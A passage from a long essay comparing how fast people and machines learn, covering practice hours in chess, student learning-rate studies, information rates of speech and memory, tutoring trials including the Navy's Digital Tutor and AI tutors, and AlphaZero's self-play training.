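These percentages describe differences between people who have all practised a great deal, so a low figure is compatible with practice being indispensable. If every pianist in a study had practised for 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even if none of them could have played without it. The shortest time to mastery matters more than the variance for the claim that human learning is slow, and no master among the 34 reached that level in under 3,000 hours.

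### How much students differ in speed

Chess players choose what to study and estimate their hours afterwards, but educational software records every attempt, so Koedinger and his colleagues could use it to measure learning much more directly. They used 27 sets of records from tutoring programs, online courses and educational games, in subjects including mathematics, science, languages and computer science. The students ranged from primary school to college.

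Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, describe the statistical model behind the results. It treats each student's progress on a skill as a straight line:

log-odds of a correct answer = starting level + gain per attempt × number of earlier attempts

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and using their logarithm keeps the predicted accuracy between 0 and 100%. In the model, each student and each skill has its own starting level and gain per attempt. Koedinger and his colleagues then compared students a quarter of the way up the range with students three quarters of the way up.

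| What differs between the students | Attempts to reach 80%, lower student | Attempts to reach 80%, higher student |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | about 13 | about 4 |
| Gain per attempt | about 8 | about 7 |

Koedinger and his colleagues found that students differed greatly in what they already knew but very little in how fast they improved. They concluded that gaps in achievement come from unequal opportunities to learn, not unequal ability to learn. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, found the same pattern among more than 15,000 users of a mathematics program made by their employer, Carnegie Learning. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* extends the finding to college chemistry, using more than 612,000 recorded interactions. Students with weak mathematics started further behind on the topics that needed it, but they learned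 those topics at nearly the same rate as everyone else.

All of this work fits a straight line to students' attempts, and Lee and colleagues show how much the estimates depend on that choice. Learning usually slows down as a student improves, so a line through the first five attempts is steep, while a line through 300 is nearly flat. Students in these records stopped at very different points, partly because some programs move students on as soon as they master a skill and give more exercises to those who struggle. In one online course, 16% of the practice sequences contained 80% of all the attempts, so those long sequences dominated the estimates.

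Lee and colleagues refitted the model to 26 of the 27 sets of records. In the 20 sets where they could keep only the first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in learning speed more than doubled in the typical set, while the spread in starting levels hardly changed. They also fitted short and long sequences separately in nine sets. The spread in speed was larger among the short sequences in all nine, typically more than three times as large. The small spread is therefore partly a product of which attempts go into the model, though the new estimates are not necessarily closer to the truth, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that students learn at very different speeds. The Carnegie Learning replication used the same model on the same kind of records, so it does not resolve this criticism.

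Skycak argues in *Critique of Paper* that some of the large spread in starting levels could reflect differences in learning speed, a question that more data of this kind could not settle. Students usually get a lesson before the exercises begin, and the model counts whatever they learn from it as part of their starting level. A student who grasps the lesson at once and a student who learns almost nothing from it could then show the same gain per attempt, although the first learned much faster. Skycak also considers the measured speeds less alike than the word "astonishing" suggests. Lee and colleagues put the gap between the two compared students at roughly one percentage point per attempt, while the typical gain around 65% accuracy is only about two points.

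Even a perfect measure of gain per attempt would leave out how long each attempt takes. If two students both need seven attempts, but one spends a minute on each and the other spends five, the first learns faster. This may partly explain why the students look so similar and the chess masters do not. The software also did much of the work that the chess players had to do themselves. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, the students in the original study were answering questions and getting immediate feedback. Someone had already divided the subject into skills and written exercises for each of them. The similarity between students, if it is real, may hold only under these conditions.

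### Fields in which practice brings little expertise

Practice also matters more in some fields than in others. According to Sotala, a 2014 meta-analysis by Brooke Macnamara, Hambrick and Frederick Oswald found that practice contributed more to performance in more predictable activities. This fits James Shanteau's 1992 comparison of professions, in which livestock judges, grain inspectors and test pilots perform well, while court judges, personnel selectors and people who interpret lie-detector tests do not.

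The people who do badly in Shanteau's comparison lack the fixed criteria, repeated tasks and prompt results that weather forecasters have, though they are no less educated and many of them practise for decades. A grain inspector can have a sample tested, but a personnel selector sees how the chosen candidate turns out and never learns how the rejected ones would have done. Shanteau's list summarises other people's research on each profession, and better records could change which side a profession falls on.

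In 2009, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out conditions for skilled intuition, including stable links between cues and events and long practice with quick, clear feedback. Medicine and firefighting have fairly stable links. Poker and warfare also have stable links, even though they involve a lot of luck, because the best move reliably improves the chances of success.

Luck slows learning by a calculable amount. Suppose one way of playing a hand wins 55% of the time, and a player wants to know whether it is better than an even bet. Over 100 hands, chance alone typically moves the share of wins by about five percentage points, as much as the advantage itself. Over 400 hands, that falls to about two and a half points, and the advantage only then begins to stand out. A poker player can play 400 hands in days, but someone who makes one comparable business decision a week would need nearly eight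 years to make 400.

A more intelligent learner could learn more from each attempt by looking at more than whether it succeeded. For example, a doctor who sees why a treatment failed learns more than one who sees only that it failed. But if the only evidence is whether each attempt succeeded, even a more intelligent learner can't get as much information from 100 cases as from 400.

People can sometimes improve the feedback they learn from. The accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance for events three to five years away, but the Good Judgment Project asked about nearer events and scored every forecast. Its superforecasters improved their Brier score from 0.25 in the first year to 0.07 in the second. The second year's questions may have been easier, and working in teams helped, but the improvement is still far larger than one would expect in a field where nobody scores forecasts.

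How much time a machine could save depends on what makes learning slow for people. Some of the delay comes from human limits such as fatigue and forgetting. A person who practices chess for three hours a day needs ten years to reach 11,000 hours, while a learner that never tired could practice around the clock and get there in 15 months, even at human speed. Almost none of the delay in chess comes from waiting for real-world results, because a computer can finish a game against itself in seconds and the result is available at once.

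A surgeon who wants to know whether a new kind of heart valve lasts ten years has to wait ten years, and so does any machine that learns from the same patients. A thousand surgeons who pooled their cases would collect enough patients sooner, but they would still have to follow those patients for ten years. Slow experiments, including those in AI research, require the same kind of wait.

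## How much information a person takes in, keeps and speaks

A learner does not need to wait for results that other people have already seen if those people can pass on what they learned. How long passing it on takes depends on how fast one person can express knowledge and how fast another can absorb it. Researchers have estimated both speeds in bits per second, but they count bits in different ways.

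### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits a second. One of their examples is a typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. Each letter carries only about one bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess what comes next:

2 words per second × 5 letters per word × 1 bit per letter = 10 bits per second

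Typists rely on this predictability, since they slow down sharply when copying random letters. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate includes only differences that change the outcome of the task, such as which key a typist presses, and not how hard they press it.

Slow fingers do not seem to explain the low figure, because people are also slow when they only have to memorise. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder memorised a cube in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits a second. Another champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards at about 18 bits a second, and a third memorised binary digits for five minutes at about 5 bits a second.

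These figures, which Zheng and Meister collected from records and earlier experiments, run from about 5 bits a second to as many as 50 for recognising objects, so ten is a rough order of magnitude. That is a tiny fraction of the 1.6 billion bits a second that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit. The rate is low partly because people think about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another. Zheng and Meister know of no convincing explanation for why the brain works this way.

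The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepts the estimate for conscious tasks but objects that unconscious processes such as walking could run at much higher rates, according to a summary by his employer, Case Western Reserve University (2025). Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing posture takes about 465 bits a second (14 × 3.32 bits × 10) if 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions and the body sets them ten times a second.

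That calculation treats every position as equally likely, which is like ignoring how predictable English is. A walker's posture at one moment largely determines the next, so the true figure for walking could be far lower. The figure for a gymnast could be higher, because ten positions per joint is too coarse to describe a gymnast's movements. Sauerbrei's objection still holds, but the figure of 465 does not measure how fast anyone controls their body.

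Zheng and Meister also consider whether people absorb a great deal unconsciously. They cite experiments in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of kittens' visual systems. The kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning that narrower range takes only log2(180/40), or about two bits. This argument works well for simple visual statistics but is much weaker for learning to ride a bicycle, which requires many muscles to work together in ways that vary with speed and balance.

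### How fast people speak and read

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, estimated that speech conveys about 39 bits a second. They multiplied the number of syllables spoken per second by the information in each syllable, which depends on how hard the syllable is to guess. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from the French national research centre (CNRS), gives 5 to 8 bits per syllable across the 17 languages studied. Five bits equals a choice among 32 equally likely syllables, and eight bits a choice among 256.

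Speakers of languages with less information per syllable make up for it by talking faster. To convey 39 bits a second, speakers need nearly eight syllables a second in a language with 5 bits per syllable, and about five in a language with 8. According to Language Magazine, Japanese and Spanish speakers say about one and a half times as many syllables per second as Vietnamese and Thai speakers.

Zheng and Meister give only 13 bits a second for listening to English, although the listener hears the same words the speaker says. They assume a presentation at 160 words a minute and one bit per letter, or five bits per word. At that pace, 39 bits a second would mean almost 15 bits per word. Most of the difference comes from how much context each method uses to predict what comes next. A listener who follows the subject can guess much of a sentence, and every correct guess reduces the information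 the words provide.

People read silently about 50% faster than a presenter normally speaks. Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies and found an average of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction and 260 for fiction. If each letter carries one bit of information, the non-fiction rate is about 20 bits a second.

### How much people retain

In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) estimated from rates of learning and forgetting that an adult's long-term memory holds around a billion bits. Merkle (1988) describes the experiments behind the estimate in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*. People read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and short passages of music, then took tests minutes or days later. The tests often used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which could detect even a vague memory.

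Landauer often compared the scores of people who had studied some material with those of people who had never seen it, to allow for answers anyone could guess. He converted the difference into bits and divided by the time spent studying. People retained about two bits a second, whatever the kind of material.

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) explain in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* that Landauer imagined memory storing each picture as a random code. Longer codes make it less likely that a new picture matches an old one by accident. We can try the method on a 1967 experiment that the psychologist Lionel Standing describes. People saw 612 pictures for about six seconds each, then picked the familiar picture from a pair 98% of the time.

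Suppose they had to guess whenever the new picture's code matched one of the 612 stored codes. Half of their guesses would be right, so 2% errors imply accidental matches in 4% of the pairs. If b is the number of bits in each code:

612 / 2^b = 0.04, so b is about 14

Fourteen bits in six seconds is 2.3 bits a second, close to Landauer's figure. But the result depends heavily on how long people look at each picture. In *Perception and memory for pictures*, Standing, Conezio and Haber showed people 2,560 pictures for ten seconds each, and the viewers recognised more than 90% of them. The same calculation gives 13 to 14 bits per picture, or about 1.4 bits a second. Showing each picture for only one second did not seriously reduce recognition, which would raise the rate to around 13 bits a second. The steady two bits a second may therefore partly reflect the pace that experimenters chose.

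The tests are also easy to pass, because someone can tell a familiar picture from a random new one without remembering much detail. A harder test might show that people remember more bits. Merkle considers the lifetime estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten.

Lack of storage space in the brain probably doesn't explain why the total is so low. Zheng and Meister multiply about 10^14 connections between neurons by five bits each and get 5 × 10^14 bits, or 500,000 times Landauer's estimate. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that every combination of connection strengths would produce a working brain. They also calculate that a person who took in 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire about 30 billion bits, a tiny fraction of that capacity.

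### What it takes to know a language

Mollica and Piantadosi estimated the total information in an adult's knowledge of English, rather than a rate. The total is the number of bits needed to pick out that knowledge from the possibilities open to a child who knows nothing. Most of their estimates assume a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms.

| Knowledge | Best guess, in bits | Range | Basis of the best guess |
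|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 | 375 to 1,500 | 50 sounds at 15 bits each |
| Forms of words | 400,000 | 200,000 to 640,000 | 10 bits per word |
| Meanings of words | 12 million | 0.55 million to 40 million | 300 bits per word |
| How common words are | 80,000 | 40,000 to 120,000 | 2 bits per word |
| Grammar | 697 | 134 to 1,394 | structures of 111 sentences |

"Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition" estimates the information in grammar by counting the ways to group the words in a sentence. Three words can be grouped in two ways, so choosing the right grouping takes one bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 groupings, so choosing takes 14 bits. For word frequency, the paper reports a test in which 251 people chose the more common of two words. They were right 76.6% of the time, about what one would expect from people who sort words into four levels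 of frequency, which takes two bits per word.

The total is about 12.5 million bits, nearly all of it from the meanings of words. The estimate for meanings is the least certain, because it treats a meaning as a position in an abstract space with 300 dimensions and allows one bit for each dimension. Psychologists have no accepted theory of meaning to check it against. The total leaves out accents, tone of voice and the knowledge of what to say in a given situation.

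At two bits a second, a child would need about 1,700 hours to retain 12.5 million bits, or less than four months at 16 waking hours a day. Mollica and Piantadosi spread the learning over 18 years, at about 1,900 bits a day. Children also learn many other things in that time, but the gap suggests that storing the finished knowledge is a small part of the work. They first have to infer what thousands of words mean from the situations in which people use them.

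Chess gives a similar result. There are 12 kinds of piece, counting colour, and 64 squares, so specifying a piece and its square takes at most 9.6 bits. A chunk of four pieces takes about 38 bits, and 50,000 such chunks take 1.9 million bits. Retaining them at Landauer's rate would take about 270 hours, whereas Gobet and Campitelli's masters typically practised for 11,000 hours. The calculation leaves out knowledge of which moves suit each chunk, but that knowledge would have to be 40 times as large as the chunks to account for the remaining hours.

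### Speaking a billion bits and retaining them

Speaking a billion bits at 39 bits a second takes about 7,100 hours, or nearly two and a half years at eight hours a day. Retaining them at two bits a second takes about 139,000 hours, or 24 years at 16 hours a day. On these figures, the listener's memory is the limit, because people retain information about 20 times more slowly than they speak it. Other ways of counting change the result considerably.

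| Activity | Bits per second | Hours for a billion bits |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking, counted by syllables | 39 | 7,100 |
| Speaking, at one bit per letter | 13 | 21,000 |
| Memorising cards, champion | 18 | 16,000 |
| Memorising binary digits, champion | 5 | 57,000 |
| Retaining ordinary material, Landauer | 2 | 139,000 |

If speech carries 13 bits a second, retention is only about six or seven times slower than speech. A card champion can memorise faster than such a speaker talks, but only with trained techniques, and he needs to remember the cards for minutes rather than years. The claim that absorption is slower than speech is therefore most plausible for ordinary listeners who want lasting knowledge.

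Even then, the ratio of 20 to 1 means little by itself, because the speech figure measures how unpredictable the syllables are, while Landauer's measures how well people answer questions afterwards. Someone who understands a lecture can forget its exact wording without losing anything useful, so they don't need to retain many of the bits the speaker produced. A fair comparison would use the same lecture and the same definition of a bit for both speaker and listener.

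### Skills, equations and faces

Neither the speech rate nor Landauer's tests cover skills that people cannot put into words. Merkle notes that Landauer did not measure learning to ride a bicycle. A teacher can describe how to balance in a few sentences, but the pupil still has to practise. The fire lieutenant who sensed danger before the floor collapsed could not at first explain his decision, and explaining it was probably harder for him than understanding the explanation would have been for a colleague.

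Bits also do not measure usefulness. A thousand remembered faces, at 14 bits each, take up 14,000 bits. Newton's equation F = ma takes up perhaps a few dozen, yet an engineer can use it to predict the motion of any number of objects. The equation is so short only because the engineer already knows what force, mass and acceleration mean. Explaining it to someone who doesn't takes many more words and some practice with examples.

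How quickly a person can pass on knowledge depends as much on what the listener already knows as on the number of bits spoken. A chess master can describe a position to another master by naming the opening and a few unusual details, but would have to tell a beginner where every piece is. Two experts can share a great deal in a short conversation because both spent years learning the background it assumes.

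### A faster channel into the brain

Elon Musk has described slow communication between people and computers as a "bandwidth problem" that brain implants could solve. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would work just as well. In an early study by Pierce and colleagues, people reading words aloud as fast as they could reached 40 to 50 bits a second, while a telephone line could carry about 50,000.

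Experiments with faster speech also suggest that the limit lies in the listener. *A Lingering Question Addressed* cites several studies in which people still understood recordings well at up to 275 words a minute. That is about 70% faster than a normal presentation, so speeding up a lecture can save time. But 275 words a minute is also close to the speed of silent reading, as one would expect if comprehension limits both listening and reading.

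The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may not be able to overcome the speed limit on conscious thought. That is a reasonable expectation for implants that send signals for a person to interpret, though such implants could still help people who cannot speak or move. The evidence is less relevant to a device that changed the brain's connections directly, because its user would not need to absorb a message. But its designers would have to know how that particular brain stores knowledge, whereas a copied model's weights already fit the program that runs them.

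## Teaching, and the growing amount there is to learn

A teacher can make better use of a pupil's time by choosing what to practise next and catching mistakes early, but cannot speed up the pupil's memory. Researchers can measure how much such guidance helps by assigning pupils to tutors at random, but could not measure it from the ratings of coached chess players.

### How much a tutor adds

The best-known result comes from *The 2 Sigma Problem* (Bloom, 1984), which reports experiments by two doctoral students, Anania and Burke. They taught probability or cartography to American children in grades four, five and eight, over 11 lessons in three weeks. Each child was randomly assigned to an ordinary class of about 30, a "mastery learning" class of the same size, or a tutor who taught one to three children at a time. In mastery learning, the teacher gives the usual lessons but follows each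 test with corrective work and a second test.

Education researchers usually report such results as an effect size, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. If an ordinary class averages 60 marks with a standard deviation of 10, an effect size of 2 means the tutored pupils average 80. Bloom reported an effect size of about 2 for tutoring, with the average tutored pupil doing better than 98% of the ordinary class, and about 1 for mastery learning.

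Tutoring produced only part of this gain. The tutored pupils also took the mastery tests and did corrective work, and classes that did both without a tutor gained one standard deviation. Tutored pupils spent more than 90% of their lessons working, against 65% in the ordinary class, so they got nearly 40% more practice in the same lesson time. The lessons also covered a narrow topic and lasted only three weeks. In the same paper, Bloom's table of other research gives an effect size of 0.4 for tutoring by fellow pupils. According to No More Marking's *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading*, the 2 sigma claim has led to bad policy and billions in wasted spending.

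Later reviews found much smaller effects. VanLehn (2012) presented results from his 2011 review of human tutors and tutoring software. Answer-based programs tell students only whether their final answer is right. Step-based programs respond to each step, such as an equation the student enters. Substep-based programs also ask about the reasoning behind each step. The figure for human tutors comes from *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, a University of Pennsylvania summary of the same review.

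| Kind of tutoring | Effect size, compared with no tutoring | Where an average student would end up |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-based program | 0.31 | 62nd percentile |
| Step-based program | 0.76 | 78th percentile |
| Substep-based program | 0.40 | 66th percentile |
| Human tutor | 0.79 | 79th percentile |

These figures suggest that most of the benefit of tutoring comes from feedback on each step, which software can provide about as well as a person. Many people had assumed that tutoring works better the more often tutor and student interact. The kinds of program differed in the subjects and students they taught, so the low figure for substep-based programs does not prove that asking students about their reasoning does harm.

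*Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016) combined 50 evaluations and found a median effect size of 0.66 compared with conventional teaching. The improvement depended heavily on whether researchers used a standardised test or one written locally, which may match the lessons more closely.

An effect size does not measure how much faster students learned, because the same gain in marks might take an hour or a month of ordinary study. Training time is a more direct measure. When the US Navy converted introductory technical courses to self-paced computer versions, trainees finished in 10 to 31% less time and did no worse in later courses, according to *An Analysis of Personalized Learning Systems for Navy Training and Education Settings* (Robbins, 2016). If a 31% saving applied to an entire ten-year training, the training would take about seven years.

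### The Navy's Digital Tutor

A much larger speed-up has been claimed for the Digital Tutor, a program that trained new sailors to run and repair ships' computer networks. The Navy was training about 2,000 such technicians a year, but technicians at sea sent about 5,000 problems a year to civilian experts on shore. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, paid for the program and wanted it to give recruits years' worth of experience in 16 weeks.

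Fletcher and Morrison (2014), in *Accelerating Development of Expertise*, describe how the developers built the program. The developers first auditioned experts as tutors, each in a half-hour session with a student, and chose 24. These tutors taught most of a 16-week course one to one while the developers recorded every conversation, then turned the recordings into software. Recruiting the tutors and running the course took about half the budget.

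Trainees had to fix real faults in the same network software that ships used. The program tracked what each trainee did, inferred what he had misunderstood, and chose the next problem accordingly. It asked why something had happened, even when the trainee had answered correctly, and rarely gave the answer or a direct hint. Everyone spent about a week on each topic, and trainees who finished early got harder problems. When the program could not handle a conversation, it called a Navy instructor.

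The main evaluation compared 12 Digital Tutor trainees with 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course and 12 experienced technicians. The technicians had served 9.6 years on average, and their superiors and colleagues had selected them as especially good. All three groups took a knowledge test and an interview. They also repaired faulty networks in teams of three for two and a half days, did a security exercise, and designed a network. In the table, a positive effect size means the Digital Tutor trainees did better.

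| Test | Compared with experienced technicians | Compared with classroom graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing networks | 4.19 | 7.98 |
| Knowledge test | 3.11 | 3.54 |
| Interview | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| Designing a network | 0.74 (could be chance) | 1.52 |
| Security exercise | -0.97 (could be chance) | -0.03 (could be chance) |

*DARPA Digital Tutor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites figures showing that the program's trainees solved 104 of the 140 repair problems they attempted, the experienced technicians 52 of 100, and the classroom graduates 33 of 87. The security results fit the idea that the tutoring made the difference, since the developers had found no suitable tutor for that topic and trainees learned it mostly from lectures.

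These results do not show that the program compressed nearly ten years of experience into four months. The experienced technicians reliably beat the new classroom graduates only on security, and they scored slightly lower on the knowledge test, though that difference could be due to chance. Either technicians learn surprisingly little about networks in a decade at sea, or the tests favoured people fresh from a course. Robbins suggests the second explanation, because technicians on a ship often specialise in a few duties and get little practice with the rest. The comparison with the classroom course is more convincing, since the program's trainees did much better after training for less than half as long. But each group had only 12 people, and the courses differed in content as well as method.

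Fletcher and Morrison also compared the software with the human tutors it was based on. Sailors taught mostly by human tutors averaged 143.8 points on two parts of the knowledge test, and those who used the software averaged 157.8. With 12 sailors in each group, the difference could be due to chance, but the software seems to have kept most of what made the tutors effective.

The program also worked in civilian training. Ninety-seven military veterans took an 18-week version, and all but one of those who looked for work in computing found it within six months, at a median salary of $73,000. The project had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many would have found such jobs after an ordinary course.

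### Why few others copied it

The Navy's own evaluation, which Robbins describes, was far less favourable. In 2016 the Navy surveyed 58 graduates of a 27-week course that included the Digital Tutor, 59 graduates of the ordinary 37-week course, and their supervisors. The survey covered 33 important job tasks. Supervisors rated the ordinary graduates higher on four tasks and saw no reliable difference on the other 29. The Digital Tutor's graduates rated themselves higher on three tasks.

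The supervisors knew which course each sailor had taken, and this may have influenced their ratings. But they were judging ordinary work over a longer period, while the earlier evaluation had tested sailors for a few days on problems much like those in the course. Even if the two groups were equally good, the Digital Tutor's graduates had reached that level ten weeks sooner.

The Navy put the cost of the Digital Tutor course at $88,000 per student, against $56,000 for the ordinary course. Robbins values the ten weeks saved at $10,360 per sailor, about a third of the $32,000 difference. Fletcher and Morrison cite a 2010 calculation by Cohn and Fletcher that instead put the cost of the classroom route about $180,000 higher per learner. But that calculation assumed classroom graduates would need seven more years of on-the-job training to catch up, which is badly wrong if the supervisors were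 right.

Even if the Navy had been convinced of the benefits, it would have had to pay to develop a similar program for each new subject. Robbins cites estimates that such a program takes up to 200 hours of work for each hour of instruction. At 200 hours, a 16-week course of 40 hours a week would take 128,000 hours to develop, or about 64 people working for a year. Fletcher and Morrison add that one organisation usually pays for the development while another gets the benefits years later.

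Other developers also had little to copy. Matuschak, in notes also titled *DARPA Digital Tutor*, considers the published description not detailed enough to build on, and complains that later papers repeat the text of the 2014 report without adding design details. He traces the work to the company Acuitus, which went on to sell computer training based on it, mainly for veterans. Fletcher reported that specialists at a 2017 workshop agreed digital tutors were ready for wider use, but their agreement did not bring funding.

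### AI tutors, and AI that does the work

Language models could remove much of this cost, because they can already discuss most school subjects without months of recordings. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Harvard that compared an AI tutor with a physics class in which students worked on problems together and got feedback from the lecturer. Students learned more with the AI tutor, and in less time. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning: a re-analysis* (2026) explains that the trial had a crossover design, in which students switch between the two ways of learning. This makes it unlikely that the result came from one group having stronger students.

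In the published paper, the median gain with the AI tutor was more than double the gain in class. If that is right, students with the tutor learned at least twice as fast by that test, since they also spent less time. Doubling the gain raises the final score by a smaller proportion. From the average starting score of 2.75 points, a student who gained two points would finish with 4.75, about 27% more than the 3.75 of a student who gained one. The lessons were also too short to show whether students would keep up that pace for a year, or how much they would remember afterwards.

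The Harvard tutor was more than a general chatbot. KQED reports that Kestin gave it the exercises and feedback notes he planned to use in class, and that it had instructions to make students try a problem before revealing the answer. Much of its success may therefore be due to the people who wrote the lesson. Preparing the lesson and instructions is still much less work than building the Digital Tutor, but teachers would have to do it for every course.

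Other trials kept people more closely involved. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes one by Google and the education company Eedi, in which 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 got help with mathematics by text chat. An AI system drafted the replies, and a human tutor approved or edited each one before the pupil saw it. This trial and a second one found that AI could improve pupils' results. A World Bank trial in Nigeria reported better English scores among pupils who used a chatbot in after-school sessions with a teacher. The comparison group had no such sessions, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra teaching time.

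AI can also leave people knowing less. In a study of secondary school pupils in Turkey by Bastani and colleagues (2025), those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems than pupils without one, but did worse in a later exam without chatbots. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help largely avoided this harm. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that programmers who could use an AI assistant while learning an unfamiliar code library knew less about it in a later test than those who could not.

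The most likely explanation is that the ordinary chatbot did the part of the work that pupils would have learned from. Students using educational software typically need about seven attempts to master a skill, and copying an answer from a chatbot hardly counts as one. The Digital Tutor and the Harvard tutor both made learners try first. Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* cites four recent randomised trials as grounds for optimism about the benefits, but lists dependence on the AI among the risks. A pupil's performance with AI help is therefore a poor measure of how much they have learned.

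### What chess and Go players learned from programs

In all these trials, the pupils were learning things that many people already knew. Game programs can be used to test whether people can also learn something that only a machine has discovered. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any person. Any chess knowledge it has that people lack is stored in its weights, where nobody can read it directly.

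Schut and colleagues looked for such knowledge in the numbers that AlphaZero's network computes while it evaluates a position. They called a pattern in these numbers a concept if it distinguished one kind of position or plan from another. Many concepts were useless for teaching, so they kept only those that another network could learn from examples and that were rare in human games. They then gave four grandmasters chess positions to solve, showed them AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and tested them on new positions. The grandmasters did better on the new positions than on the first set.

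Four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice with that type of puzzle. The method is also slower than copying a file. The researchers had to find each concept, check that it was teachable and choose examples, which each grandmaster then had to study. The concepts came without names or explanations, so the players had to work out the idea behind the moves, much as they would from a strong opponent's games. They could do this because they already knew so much chess.

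Go gives evidence on a larger scale. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and professionals later began to study with programs of similar strength. Shin and colleagues (2023) used such a program to judge professionals' moves from before and after strong programs appeared. The quality of the moves rose afterward, and players also tried more moves that nobody had played before in the same position.

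The timing suggests that the programs helped, though the study could not assign some players to train without them. Some of the improvement may also come from memorising the programs' opening moves, which players can do without understanding them. Even so, after people had played Go for thousands of years, the best players still had something to learn from the programs. Players improved over years of study and did not reach the programs' level.

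### The burden of knowledge

If discoveries accumulate, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge and tested it in a 2009 paper. He argued that people are born knowing nothing, so as knowledge in a field grows, newcomers have to train for longer or learn a narrower part of it. Narrower experts then need colleagues who know the rest. Jones therefore expected inventors to start later, specialise more and work in larger teams, and he found all three trends in American patent records.

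The argument depends on new knowledge building on old, and an experiment Bloom describes supports this for school subjects. In the first week of a second-year algebra or French course, some classes spent three to four hours relearning what they had missed in the first year, while others spent the time on a general review. On the first test, after two weeks of the new course, the classes that had filled their gaps scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher. Gaps in earlier knowledge can evidently slow later learning a great deal, although the experiment tested school pupils rather than inventors.

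Suppose a researcher has 45 years for training and work together:

productive years = 45 - years of training

If a researcher has 45 years for training and work, 10 years of training leave 35 productive years. Training for 15 years leaves 30, a loss of one seventh. To achieve as much over a career, the researcher would then have to produce about 17% more in each productive year (35/30 = 1.17). Each further year of training takes a larger share of the productive years that remain.

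Better teaching could reverse this for a while. A one-third cut in training time, slightly more than the Navy's best result with self-paced courses, would bring 15 years back to 10. But suppose that the amount to learn grows by 2% a year and that training time grows with it. After about 20 years, training would again take 15 years:

10 × 1.02^20 = 14.9

If the knowledge a field requires grows 2% a year, doubling the speed of learning would offset only about 35 years of growth. Teaching would have to keep improving at the same rate to stop training from getting longer. The 2% is only an example, and nobody has a good measure of how fast the necessary knowledge grows in most fields.

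The patent records fit the theory, but other causes could produce the same trends. People may start inventing later because employers demand higher degrees, even where the work does not require them. Teams may have grown because travel and communication became cheaper, or because laboratories became more willing to name people as inventors. Jones's argument is stronger because it explains the three trends together, but we can't tell from the records how much each cause contributed.

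### Better theories and narrower experts

Learners do not have to repeat the history of their field. Good theories often replace a long list of facts with something much shorter. Johannes Kepler spent years working out three laws of planetary motion from observations, and a physics student today can derive them from Newton's laws in an afternoon. Some knowledge also goes out of date. A new network technician does not need to learn the systems that the Navy has scrapped.

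How far this helps depends on the field. Physics has a few principles that cover many cases, while a doctor has to know hundreds of diseases that no short theory predicts. Even a short theory takes practice to use, and a student who can write down Newton's laws may still need many exercises before he can apply them to a bridge. Inventors have been starting later and specialising more. Unless those trends have other causes, better theories have slowed the growth in how much people must learn but have not stopped it.

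Specialisation is the other way to cope with the growing amount there is to learn, and it can save a great deal of training. Suppose a project needs knowledge that takes 20 years to learn, and two people each have 45 years for training and work. If both learn all of it, they have 50 productive years between them. If each learns a different half in 10 years, they have 70. Specialising gives them more productive time as long as they lose fewer than 20 of those 70 years, about 29%, to explaining things to each other and waiting for each other's work.

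That loss depends on how much background the specialists share, and they save training time precisely by not learning each other's subjects. They may also miss connections between their fields, because someone has to know a little of both to see that a question is worth asking. A team can keep one or two members with broader training to spot these connections, but those members need some of the extra years of training that specialisation was meant to save.

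## How much experience machines need to learn

People specialise because learning takes so long. A machine would have less need to specialise if it could learn several fields in the time a person needs for one. Its speed depends on how much it learns from each example and on how many examples it gets through in an hour:

gain per hour = gain per example × examples per hour

Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from a given number of examples. A machine with poor sample efficiency can still learn faster than a person. If a chess program learns a thousandth as much from each game as a person does but plays a million times as many games an hour, it improves a thousand times as fast.

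### AlphaZero's 44 million games

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero the rules of chess but no human games or advice. Its neural network started with random weights. For any position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the game's result. Before each move in training, the program ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network. After each game, the training process adjusted the weights to reduce this error:

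error = (z - v)² - π · log p + a penalty for large weights

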